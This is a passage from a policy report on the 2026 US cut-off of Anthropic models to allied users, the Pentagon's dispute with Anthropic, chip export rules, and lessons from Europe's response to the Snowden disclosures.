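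Defence explains part of the difference. The United States has about 55,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and both countries face North Korea and China. Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles. Much of the EU relies on American protection too, which may be why Finland and Sweden joined Pax Silica before the EU did. But the European Commission writes technology rules without commanding an army, while the Japanese and South Korean governments each have to weigh a dispute over AI against the safety of their territory.

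Trade also matters, because every new American data centre brings orders for Korean memory and Japanese equipment. Both countries therefore profit from a boom they might otherwise resent, while most European companies are customers for American AI. The EU also has a far larger market to use as leverage than any of the other three.

Brookings offers a simpler explanation: allies follow Washington because they have not built a framework of their own. If so, Japan and South Korea might join a credible alternative. Under the defence argument, they would probably do so only if Washington did not mind.

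### What stands in the way

Washington may object to middle powers acting together. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter saying that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The main target was probably a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could cover a project made up only of US allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

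Allies also disagree about which danger comes first. Canada faces American tariffs and wants to depend less on the United States. Japan and South Korea worry more about China and have a history of mistrusting each other, including the chemicals dispute. They might share research on industrial robots with Canada and the EU but refuse to join anything that looked like a bloc against Washington. Carney's variable geometry allows for this, but it makes the group weaker in any confrontation.

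Each country also wants its own company to win. Cohere and Mistral are the two leading AI developers based outside the United States and China, according to Soltys, and they compete for the same governments. Within the EU, member states argue over where to put data centres and who gets the jobs. Brookings suggests that members get access in proportion to what they contribute and decide large allocations by supermajority, so no single country could block them. France would then have to accept that some of its money might support a German or Canadian company, much as Airbus required governments to divide the work.

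The plan would also need far more money than anyone has offered. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Brookings proposes joint EU borrowing, but changes to the EU's long-term budget need every member state's agreement.

Even a coalition that solved these problems would take years to produce much. Noetra plans a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030, and the first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. Until then, the coalition's members would still need American models, or Chinese ones that they could run themselves. Brookings suggests starting with a few governments and companies that would invest in a joint project based on Noetra's work and promise to buy the results.

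## Would Washington cut allies off again?

Each of the four responses depends on a guess about what the United States will do next. Spending billions on a European model makes more sense if another shutdown is likely. Asking for guarantees makes more sense if the June shutdown was an accident that Washington also wants to avoid repeating. Relying on European law means assuming that cut-offs will be short and rare. Supporters of a coalition expect Washington to keep using its control of AI as leverage unless enough countries resist together.

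The June shutdown may have been a security measure that officials rushed out with the only legal tool they had, or it may have been an attempt to pressure a company that had defied the administration.

### The government's account

The administration says its worries began before the release of Fable 5. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic withdrew its access without any such threat. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspected use of Mythos by a China-linked group also contributed to the June order, but his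 source for this was one unnamed person.

Amazon told officials on Thursday 11 June that it had found a way round the safeguards, and at least five other companies also called them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. If that is right, the 90-minute deadline came before the export order, and officials first wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, including Americans.

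In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, uses this sequence to argue that the order was not aimed at allies. He explains that export law applies to foreign recipients, so the Commerce Department could bar a German engineer from using a model but had no obvious way to bar an American. Other laws fitted even less well. The main emergency powers law requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat largely from abroad, and it protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to stopping it, and no agency has a general power to recall AI software. In the 1990s, the government similarly restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

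Christakis criticizes how officials used the law, noting that the order covered a French specialist defending a hospital's network but not American criminals. He also cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

His argument explains the events of 12 June better than those of 26 June. By 26 June Lutnick had had two weeks to think, and his list of approved organisations was still entirely American, although export law would have let him license a British hospital or ENISA as well. Allies were probably not the target in June, but officials do not seem to have given them much thought.

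### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The first evidence of pressure is a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company refused the Pentagon's terms and insisted that nobody use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

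The German Marshall Fund noted that the Pentagon normally reserves this label for Chinese companies. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using the company on defence work. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed about his motives. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one label in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, and wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She reasoned in part that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic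 after calling it a danger.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

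Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, also worried about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A European defence minister could make the same argument against relying on American models, two of which shut down in June.

The link between this dispute and the June order is circumstantial. *The Fable Fiasco*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that officials singled out a company they disliked. Officials left GPT-5.5 alone, although the same technique worked on it. Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models. Anthropic then faced something very similar to a licence requirement.

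Sacks publicly denied the connection, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", and the White House had led efforts to repair relations with Anthropic after it. But another official said of the company, "They screwed us," and recalled that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor".

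Some of the officials' actions are also hard to explain as punishment. They had initially let Anthropic release Fable 5. OpenAI also held back a model at their request, though it had no comparable quarrel with the administration. And if the administration had been using the shutdown as leverage in the Pentagon dispute, it would presumably have raised surveillance and autonomous weapons, but none of the promises Anthropic announced when the order ended dealt with either.

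The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely alarmed and had little patience left with Anthropic. If they had trusted the company, they might have spent the weekend negotiating.

A security motive would not reassure allies much, because officials could cut them off again whenever someone finds a way round the safeguards of a powerful new model, and researchers find ways round nearly all of them. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Anthropic as saying that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An administration official told Axios that other models were safe to sell in June because they were weaker than Mythos, but each company's newer models can be expected to surpass it.

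The motive also affects what customers should do. If the administration was punishing Anthropic, the bank in Frankfurt could protect itself by keeping a contract with a second American company. If it was reacting to what the model could do, every company's newest model is at risk, and an older model would be a safer fallback.

### When the United States put pressure on partners

Washington has deliberately cut off a partner before. After President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence. It also suspended Ukrainian users' access to satellite images that the US government bought from the American company Maxar. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal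 for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington resumed military aid and intelligence sharing.

American officials withheld intelligence from Ukraine during a war to change its policy, and they got what they wanted in about a week. But Ukraine is not a treaty ally, and the intelligence belonged to the US government. Cutting off a German customer would cost an American company money and break contracts.

The International Criminal Court is a closer parallel, because it was a Microsoft customer. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Israel and the United States, and his administration sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally may not provide services to a sanctioned person. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

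Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, because the court kept its service while Khan lost his. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

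Sanctions target named people and organisations, so they are a small risk for a hospital or a bank but a much bigger one for a judge or regulator who makes a decision Washington dislikes. They would apply to an AI service as much as to email.

The chip rule of January 2025 affected whole countries, and it came from the Biden administration, so the problem does not depend on one president. The rule let 18 close partners, ten of them EU members, buy advanced AI chips with few limits. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, faced national caps of roughly 50,000 such chips up to 2027 unless buyers obtained special authorisation. The smallest planned EU gigafactory needs 75,000, so Poland, a NATO member that hosts thousands of American troops, could not have equipped one without Washington's authorisation.

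The Commission and chip companies objected publicly. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Publication mattered because it let governments see where they stood on the list and protest before anyone lost access to chips, which was not possible in June 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts data centres with Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. No EU member is on that list.

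Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States do not need a licence under this part of the rule, although the exporter must report the transaction. Microsoft could therefore equip a new data centre in Singapore while a Singaporean competitor waited for permission to buy the same chips. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

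The risk is real. Singapore itself charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Washington can also police an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the exception gives American cloud companies an advantage in five markets, and local businesses that cannot get chips will probably rent computing from them. Any of the five countries would now need American approval for a large AI data centre run by its own company.

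The rule is more predictable than the June order. It applies to data centres that provide Chinese customers with computing power above a stated threshold, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027, but it took effect on the day of publication. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so an ally that negotiates only with the Commerce Department may be talking to the wrong officials.

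### What might hold Washington back

Cutting off foreign customers is expensive for American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI owe their valuations partly to the expectation that the whole world will use their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and that the risk of another shutdown could complicate its plans to sell shares. But the companies bear this cost before the government does. Anthropic says the Pentagon's label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and even so the administration kept defending the label in court.

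The risk of losing customers to Chinese open-weight models, which Reiners emphasises, also grows slowly. A large bank would need months to test Kimi K3 and get approval for it, but the June shutdown lasted only 18 days. That risk should therefore discourage long or repeated cut-offs more than another short one.

Lutnick withdrew the June order before a court could decide whether it was legal. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that he relied on a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown calls that scope unprecedented, though it sees some factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible. A second order would therefore face a serious challenge, but allies could not count on a quick ruling.

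The Pentagon cases suggest that foreign customers' chances in court might depend on the judge. Judge Lin blocked one label within about three weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other, because it thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than leaving the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers during a war.

Congress seems more interested in adding powers than in limiting them. The remote-access bill the House passed in January would remove the main legal objection to the June order. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced, would require companies to build a way to shut down their AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes the act as a response to fears of AI escaping human control. The act does not concern foreign customers and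 would not protect them.

### How the government's power has changed since June

No published rule since June has taken away the Commerce Department's power to send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The November rule removed the export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, but the June order did not use that category. Close allies have now lost the published exemption from weight controls that the 2025 rule gave them, while the unpublished method used in June remains available.

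In practice the government's influence has grown. In June Anthropic promised officials a part in testing its models before release, and OpenAI said it was helping the administration develop a "repeatable process" for future releases. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to cross the White House.

Earlier testing should make sudden shutdowns less likely, since officials can raise objections before customers start using a model. But it could also mean foreigners get some models late or never. The bank in Frankfurt would not have built its software around such a model, so its software would keep working. But the bank would have to use a weaker model than its American competitors, and there would be no withdrawal order to challenge.

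### What would settle the question

Published criteria would help most in predicting the next order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) distinguishes two possible standards. The government could restrict only models that give an enemy significantly more capability than other available models do. Or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, on the grounds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

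Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the exploit. Officials who accepted that finding would have had little reason to act under the narrower standard, but it would not have mattered under the broader one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already tests frontier models, but Hoefer notes that no published standard links the center's findings to restrictions.

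Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish such a control in a temporary export category for new technologies. BIS used that category in 2020 for software that trains AI to recognise objects in satellite images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada. If BIS did the same for AI models, Europeans would know in advance which ones they might lose, but could still lose access to them.

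A licence exception for allies would therefore be a better sign of Washington's intentions. BIS already has one for some sensitive goods, covering 37 countries, including every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. Extending something similar to AI models, for approved organisations, would show that the department distinguishes allied users such as French hospitals from adversaries such as Russian spy agencies. If it published criteria but refused any such exception, allies could reasonably conclude that their treatment in June was deliberate policy.

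Giving allies notice would be easier. The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, while allied hospitals got no warning in June. A real emergency might not allow 90 days, but even two or three days would let a bank switch to an older model during working hours.

Without any of these, allies will have to judge by events. Each time a powerful new model is released in Europe and America on the same day, another shutdown will look a little less likely. A second shutdown would give them more evidence. If it followed a documented flaw at a company on good terms with the White House, and Americans and allies regained access together, the security explanation would look right. If Americans kept the model while Europeans lost it during a trade dispute, coercion would be the better explanation.

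The European Commission may soon bring AI Act cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. If Washington restricted European access to their models soon afterwards, allies would have much better grounds than they had in June for calling the restriction political.

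## What Europe did after the Snowden disclosures

Europeans had a comparable shock in 2013, when they learned how much of their communication American intelligence agencies could collect. Their governments looked for local suppliers, changed their laws, asked Washington for a promise and acted together at the United Nations, all early versions of responses that allies are considering now. Enough time has passed to see how each attempt ended.

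Edward Snowden, an American contractor, gave journalists many secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, and newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. One of the first was a court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over the call records of millions of customers. Another described PRISM, a programme for collecting emails, chats and files from nine American internet services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers, and US officials said the companies handed over data under legal orders. Those orders could target foreigners abroad without a judge approving each target.

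In October 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel said spying among friends was unacceptable. The White House said it was not monitoring her phone and would not do so in future, but did not deny having done so in the past. German federal prosecutors investigated but dropped the case in 2015 because they could not prove the tapping in court.

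### The promise Germany could not get

Germany first asked Washington for a "no-spy agreement", in which each country would promise not to spy on the other. On 12 August 2013, six weeks before a federal election, Merkel's chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, said that the United States had offered one, according to The Local's *Merkel 'deceived' public on No-Spy treaty* (2015). But government papers obtained by the Süddeutsche Zeitung newspaper showed that Merkel had known since 7 August that the Obama administration had agreed only to look into the idea, according to DW's *Merkel knew 'no spy' agreement with the NSA was a no-go* (2015).

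The talks on a no-spy agreement were close to collapse by January 2014. Leyendecker and Mascolo (2014), in *The Americans Lied to Us*, reported that American negotiators would not even promise to stop spying on German politicians. In May, Obama said the United States had no such agreement with any country. DW's *Merkel* (2015) reported that when Merkel was asked a year later whether her staff had lied to the public, she said "Of course not" and that the talks had made a deal seem possible.

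Germany did get some limits on American surveillance. In January 2014 Obama issued a directive that restricted how American agencies could use data they collected in bulk and gave foreigners some of the privacy safeguards that Americans had. He also said that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling security reason. But a later president could reverse these decisions, and Congress renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and again in 2024. The EU's request in June 2026 also ended without a binding promise.

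Germany also drafted a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age with Brazil, whose president, Dilma Rousseff, had postponed a state visit to Washington after reports that the NSA had spied on her too. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in December 2013. It affirms that people have the same rights online as offline and calls on governments to review their surveillance practices. The United States and its closest intelligence partners secured softer wording in a passage of the draft suggesting that mass surveillance abroad could violate human rights.

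The resolution was not binding. Its main lasting result is the post of UN expert on privacy, which the Human Rights Council created in 2015. The expert can investigate and publish reports but cannot order governments to stop spying.

### The European Parliament's inquiry

A committee of the European Parliament spent six months questioning officials, journalists and company representatives about the disclosures. On 12 March 2014 Parliament voted 544 to 78 to adopt a resolution based on the committee's report. Parliament wanted the EU to suspend Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, and an agreement that gave American investigators data on bank transfers. It also threatened to reject a planned transatlantic trade deal and called for European cloud services and better encryption.

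Parliament could not carry out most of these demands itself. The European Commission kept the agreement on bank transfers and tried to fix Safe Harbour through negotiation until the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015. The trade talks stalled for other reasons before Parliament could vote on a deal. Parliament had far more influence over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which needed its approval to become law. It voted on the GDPR the same day.

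### Replacing American suppliers

Germany's decision to drop Verizon was the clearest case of a European government leaving an American supplier. Verizon provided network connections to several federal offices, and in June 2014 the Interior Ministry announced that it would end the contract by 2015. Deutsche Telekom, which already ran the government's most sensitive connections, took over the work. The change was fairly easy because the government was the customer, a German company could provide the same service, and officials were already planning to rebuild their networks. The same ministries kept their American office software, and in 2019 the consultancy PwC found that about 96% of federal authorities used Microsoft products.

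Deutsche Telekom also proposed keeping internet traffic between German users on cables inside Germany. In February 2014 Merkel said she would discuss a European version with the French president, François Hollande, so that emails would not have to cross the Atlantic. But Germans who used Gmail would still have been sending their messages to an American company. The plan also required rival networks to exchange traffic with Deutsche Telekom, and some of them suspected it of wanting to charge them more. Germany never made the plan law, but Deutsche Telekom and two other German email providers did encrypt messages sent between them.

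Microsoft responded in November 2015 with a new cloud in Germany for which T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, would act as "data trustee" (Deutsche Telekom, 2015). Microsoft owned the data centres, in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, but T-Systems controlled access to customers' data. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model*, Microsoft employees could see the data only with permission and under T-Systems' supervision. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over a German company's files, Microsoft would not be able to reach them.

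Microsoft's German data trustee service opened in 2016. Two years later Microsoft stopped accepting new customers and adding new features, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model* reported. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary one and attracted too few customers, according to DatacenterDynamics. Microsoft closed it on 29 October 2021 and moved customers to ordinary data centres in Germany, which it runs itself. By then the trustee, Deutsche Telekom's T-Systems, had become a reseller, and Deutsche Telekom had signed a seven-year agreement that made Microsoft's Azure the preferred cloud platform in some areas of T-Systems' business.

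Even if the German cloud had succeeded, it would have given the bank in Frankfurt little protection against a shutdown like the one in June 2026. T-Systems could stop Microsoft from reading the bank's files, but it still depended on Microsoft for the software and its updates.

Germany and France started the Gaia-X cloud project in 2019. It wrote common rules so that customers could combine services from several providers and move between them, but it built no data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined. Scaleway, a French cloud company that had helped found the project, left in 2021 because it thought the American companies had too much influence.

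The EU also considered using certification to favour European suppliers. The Commission asked ENISA to reserve the highest security label for cloud providers with European headquarters and majority European ownership, according to EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign policy research institute. Several member states and American companies objected, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. The idea returned in June 2026 in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set sovereignty conditions for some public contracts.

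### How the disclosures changed the GDPR

The GDPR, which sets rules for how companies and public bodies use personal data, is the most important law that people credit to Snowden's disclosures. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, 17 months before the first documents appeared, so the disclosures cannot have prompted the proposal. Researchers disagree about how different the law would have been without them.

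*How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) argues that the disclosures reversed the debate in the European Parliament. Until June 2013, companies were winning that debate. Members had proposed more than 3,000 amendments, and Jan Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, said on 29 May that Parliament was only watering down existing law. On 6 June, Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, was still arguing that the protections in the 1995 law should be the minimum.

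Rossi then looked at newspapers in the five largest EU countries and found that the disclosures tripled coverage of internet privacy. Companies can influence a law more easily when voters are not following it, because politicians rely on the companies' expertise and don't expect voters to punish them for it. Once the subject was in the news every day, members of parliament had reason to listen to privacy groups too. The companies had also lost credibility, since the documents showed data passing from them to the NSA.

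The votes fit this account. The committee handling the bill approved a stricter version that autumn, with one member voting against. In March 2014 the full Parliament passed it with 621 votes in favour. Albrecht had expected a long argument over his changes, but said the party groups agreed on them in two hours.

Two changes to the General Data Protection Regulation show the effect of the disclosures. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. Parliament voted for 5%, and the final law allows up to 4%. After American lobbying, the Commission had also dropped an early clause restricting companies from giving data to foreign courts and authorities. Conservative members of Parliament who had been sceptical of the law asked for such a clause after the disclosures, and a weaker form of it is now Article 48.

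Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* that money, expertise and political contacts usually help a foreign multinational, but become a liability when the public is paying attention, because legislators do not want to look as if they are taking instructions from abroad. A conference paper, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, tested the same idea on five key parts of the GDPR, using position papers leaked from business groups. It found that American companies had the least influence on the parts that drew the most attention.

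*Explaining the Emergence of European Data Protection Norms* gives more of the credit to the EU's own institutions. It compares three theories and concludes that bodies such as the Commission drove the GDPR forward, often against the wishes of member states, and that the Snowden disclosures were an outside shock that helped them. This fits the dates better than the claim that the disclosures created the GDPR. It is also consistent with Rossi's evidence, most of which concerns the content of the Parliament's version. Some of that evidence comes from Albrecht and Reding, who wanted a strict law and had an interest in describing the companies' lobbying as overwhelming.

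The EU would probably have passed a new data protection law without the Snowden disclosures, but a weaker one and perhaps later. Rossi's interviewees described Germany as one of the law's fiercest opponents among the member states before June 2013, but afterwards Merkel blamed Britain for the delay. Even after Germany's shift, the EU took until 2016 to adopt the law, which began to apply in May 2018, nearly five years after the first disclosures.

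The GDPR addressed a different problem from the one Snowden revealed. It gave people rights over their personal data, such as the right to make an online shop delete it. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so the GDPR does not govern their intelligence agencies, and it does not bind the NSA. It affects surveillance mainly through its limits on sending data abroad, which became the basis for later court cases.

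### The forecast of lost sales

In 2013, many people expected customers to punish American companies even without new laws. Hans-Peter Friedrich, the German interior minister, advised anyone worried about interception to avoid services that used American servers. Jörg-Uwe Hahn, justice minister of the state of Hesse, called for a boycott.

In *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, Castro (2013) estimated that the disclosures would lose American cloud providers between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in sales from 2014 to 2016. He started from forecasts of the cloud market outside the United States, which analysts expected to reach about $114 billion in 2016. He assumed that the disclosures would reduce the American share of that market from 75% to 65% in the milder case and 55% in the worse one, a loss of $11.4 billion or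 $22.8 billion in 2016 alone.

The evidence for those assumptions was thin, as Castro acknowledged. It came mostly from a survey by an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, in June and July 2013. Among respondents outside the United States, 10% had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. Castro also mentioned Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company whose revenue rose 45% in the month after the PRISM disclosures.

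Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* gave a much higher forecast than ITIF's. It said the cost could reach $180 billion, a quarter of IT service providers' revenue, if customers' worries about spying outweighed the benefits of the cloud. In 2015 ITIF said losses would "likely far exceed" its original estimate but gave no new total, according to Fortune (2015).

Most customers valued the benefits more. The European cloud market grew sixfold to €61 billion between 2017 and 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their sales in that time, but their share fell from 29% to 15% because American companies grew much faster. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the European market. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2%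 each.

The newest figures show little change in Europe. In November 2026 Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) still put the three American companies' share at more than 70%. Other counts differ, probably because they define the market differently, but none of those cited here shows European providers gaining share. Raconteur, for example, reports that their share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020.

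The worldwide cloud market reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Together they took in about $100 billion in those three months, including their American sales, almost three times the three-year loss that Castro feared.

The disclosures may still have cost American companies money. Synergy's European series starts in 2017, after the period Castro was forecasting, and nobody can observe how fast the companies would have grown without Snowden. Even Castro's worse case had their foreign sales rising slightly between 2014 and 2016, so growth alone does not refute him. But if many European customers had left American providers for good, European providers should have kept their share after 2017, and instead they lost about half of it.

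### Why the intelligence agencies kept cooperating

Germany's own inquiry made the government's position awkward. In March 2014, the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up a committee to investigate what the NSA had done in Germany. A year later, attention shifted to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, which had been helping the Americans.

The NSA had given the BND search terms such as phone numbers and email and IP addresses. The BND checked them against communications it intercepted at its listening station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, and passed on the matches. In April 2015 German media reported that some of the terms belonged to European companies and officials. The BND had therefore helped the United States spy on Germany's partners while the German government was complaining about American spying.

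Merkel defended cooperation with American agencies as necessary against terrorism, and her office refused to publish the list of search terms, according to Gulf Times. A former judge examined the list for the government and found tens of thousands of terms that did not belong on it, many of them aimed at European governments. The committee sued for the list in the Constitutional Court and lost in 2016. The court accepted that handing it over could damage cooperation with other countries' intelligence services.

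Die Zeit (2015) reported that Germany's domestic intelligence service received XKeyscore, an NSA program for searching intercepted data, and agreed in return to share as much relevant data with the NSA as it could. The service may monitor only individual suspects, and a special parliamentary commission has to approve each operation, but in doing so the service also collects large amounts of metadata, such as who contacted whom and when.

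In May 2015 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, stopped searching internet traffic for the NSA and asked the Americans to justify each search term. It resumed by early 2016, after they agreed. Later that year the Bundestag passed a law that allowed the BND to intercept foreign communications passing through Germany but restricted spying on EU institutions and citizens. The Constitutional Court found much of the law unconstitutional in 2020, and the Bundestag wrote a stricter version.

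Germany kept cooperating with the NSA because stopping would have hurt it quickly. American intercepts had helped German police catch Islamists who were preparing bomb attacks in 2007, and no European agency could have replaced the NSA's worldwide collection. Most of the people harmed by the cooperation did not know that anyone was reading their messages. European governments also used similar methods. Castro pointed out that German law already allowed intelligence officers to monitor communications without a court order.

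ENISA is in a similar position in 2026, since Brussels kept seeking Mythos 5 for the agency while planning European models. Governments may be slowest to give up American technology in the services where it protects them most, even though a cut-off would damage those services most.

### Did Europe ever pay for a replacement?

The GDPR and several smaller changes to European law lasted, but nearly all the attempts to replace American suppliers failed or stayed small. One explanation is that passing a law takes political support once, and companies then pay most of the cost of following it, whereas a European cloud needs money and customers every year, long after press coverage has faded.

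Supporters of European technology reply that the replacements never had a fair test because they were underfunded. The supporters are mostly right about the amounts. According to Castro, France had agreed before the disclosures to put €135 million into a cloud venture. The venture became two rival companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. The disclosures should have helped both attract customers, but the telecom groups Orange and SFR had to take them over, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020.

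The largest later effort came in December 2023, when the Commission approved up to €1.2 billion in aid from seven member states for cloud projects, with about €1.4 billion more expected from companies. American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, according to Synergy Research Group, so they spend as much as those two sums combined in less than a month. Raconteur says the EU "spent billions" on cloud initiatives, but none of that money built a provider large enough to compete with Amazon.

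Lack of money was not the only problem, though. Microsoft's German cloud needed no public funding and used technology that customers already knew, but it closed because too few of them paid extra for protection from American law. The Frankfurt bank and every German ministry could have bought it in 2016. More subsidies for building data centres would not have brought in more customers. The German cloud might have stayed open if public bodies had been required to buy such services, or if governments had been willing to pay the higher price themselves.

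The record after 2013 is weak evidence that Europe cannot build alternatives, since it never tried on the necessary scale. It is better evidence of how allied governments behave after a shock. They had reasons to act, an angry public and several years to work with, but they chose not to fund the effort. A forecast that the June shutdown will produce a European frontier model needs to explain why governments would fund one this time.

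A shutdown hurts customers in a way that spying does not. A bank that would not have noticed the NSA copying its emails lost the use of some of its software in the June 2026 shutdown. Buyers have started to behave differently. In April 2026, before the shutdown, the European Commission awarded four contracts for sovereign cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years, to groups led by Post Telecom of Luxembourg, Proximus of Belgium, StackIT of Germany and Scaleway of France, according to Le Monde Informatique. The Netherlands has a framework agreement with StackIT, and Denmark's railways now include sovereignty in their tenders.

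The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) links the growing push to President Trump's return to office and to restrictions on access to some technologies. T-Systems says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, though it has an interest in saying so.

The contracts are still small. American providers invest €180 million in Europe about every two days. The Commission wants European companies to have 30% of the European market for cloud services and AI computing by 2035, but their share reaches only 17% in its most optimistic scenario and falls to 10% in its most pessimistic, according to Agence Europe. Those scenarios may not include the effect of the new law, in which case the law would have to produce nearly all of the increase needed to reach the target. If the market only doubled by 2035, European providers would have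 to quadruple their sales to reach 30%.

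## How the data-transfer rulings changed practice

After the 2013 disclosures, European judges won more concessions from the United States than European governments did. They twice struck down the arrangement under which American companies received Europeans' personal data, and each time the United States offered new safeguards to replace it. American agencies kept their main surveillance programme throughout. Companies went without the most convenient legal basis for transatlantic data transfers for almost four years in total.

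### Adequacy and "essentially equivalent" protection

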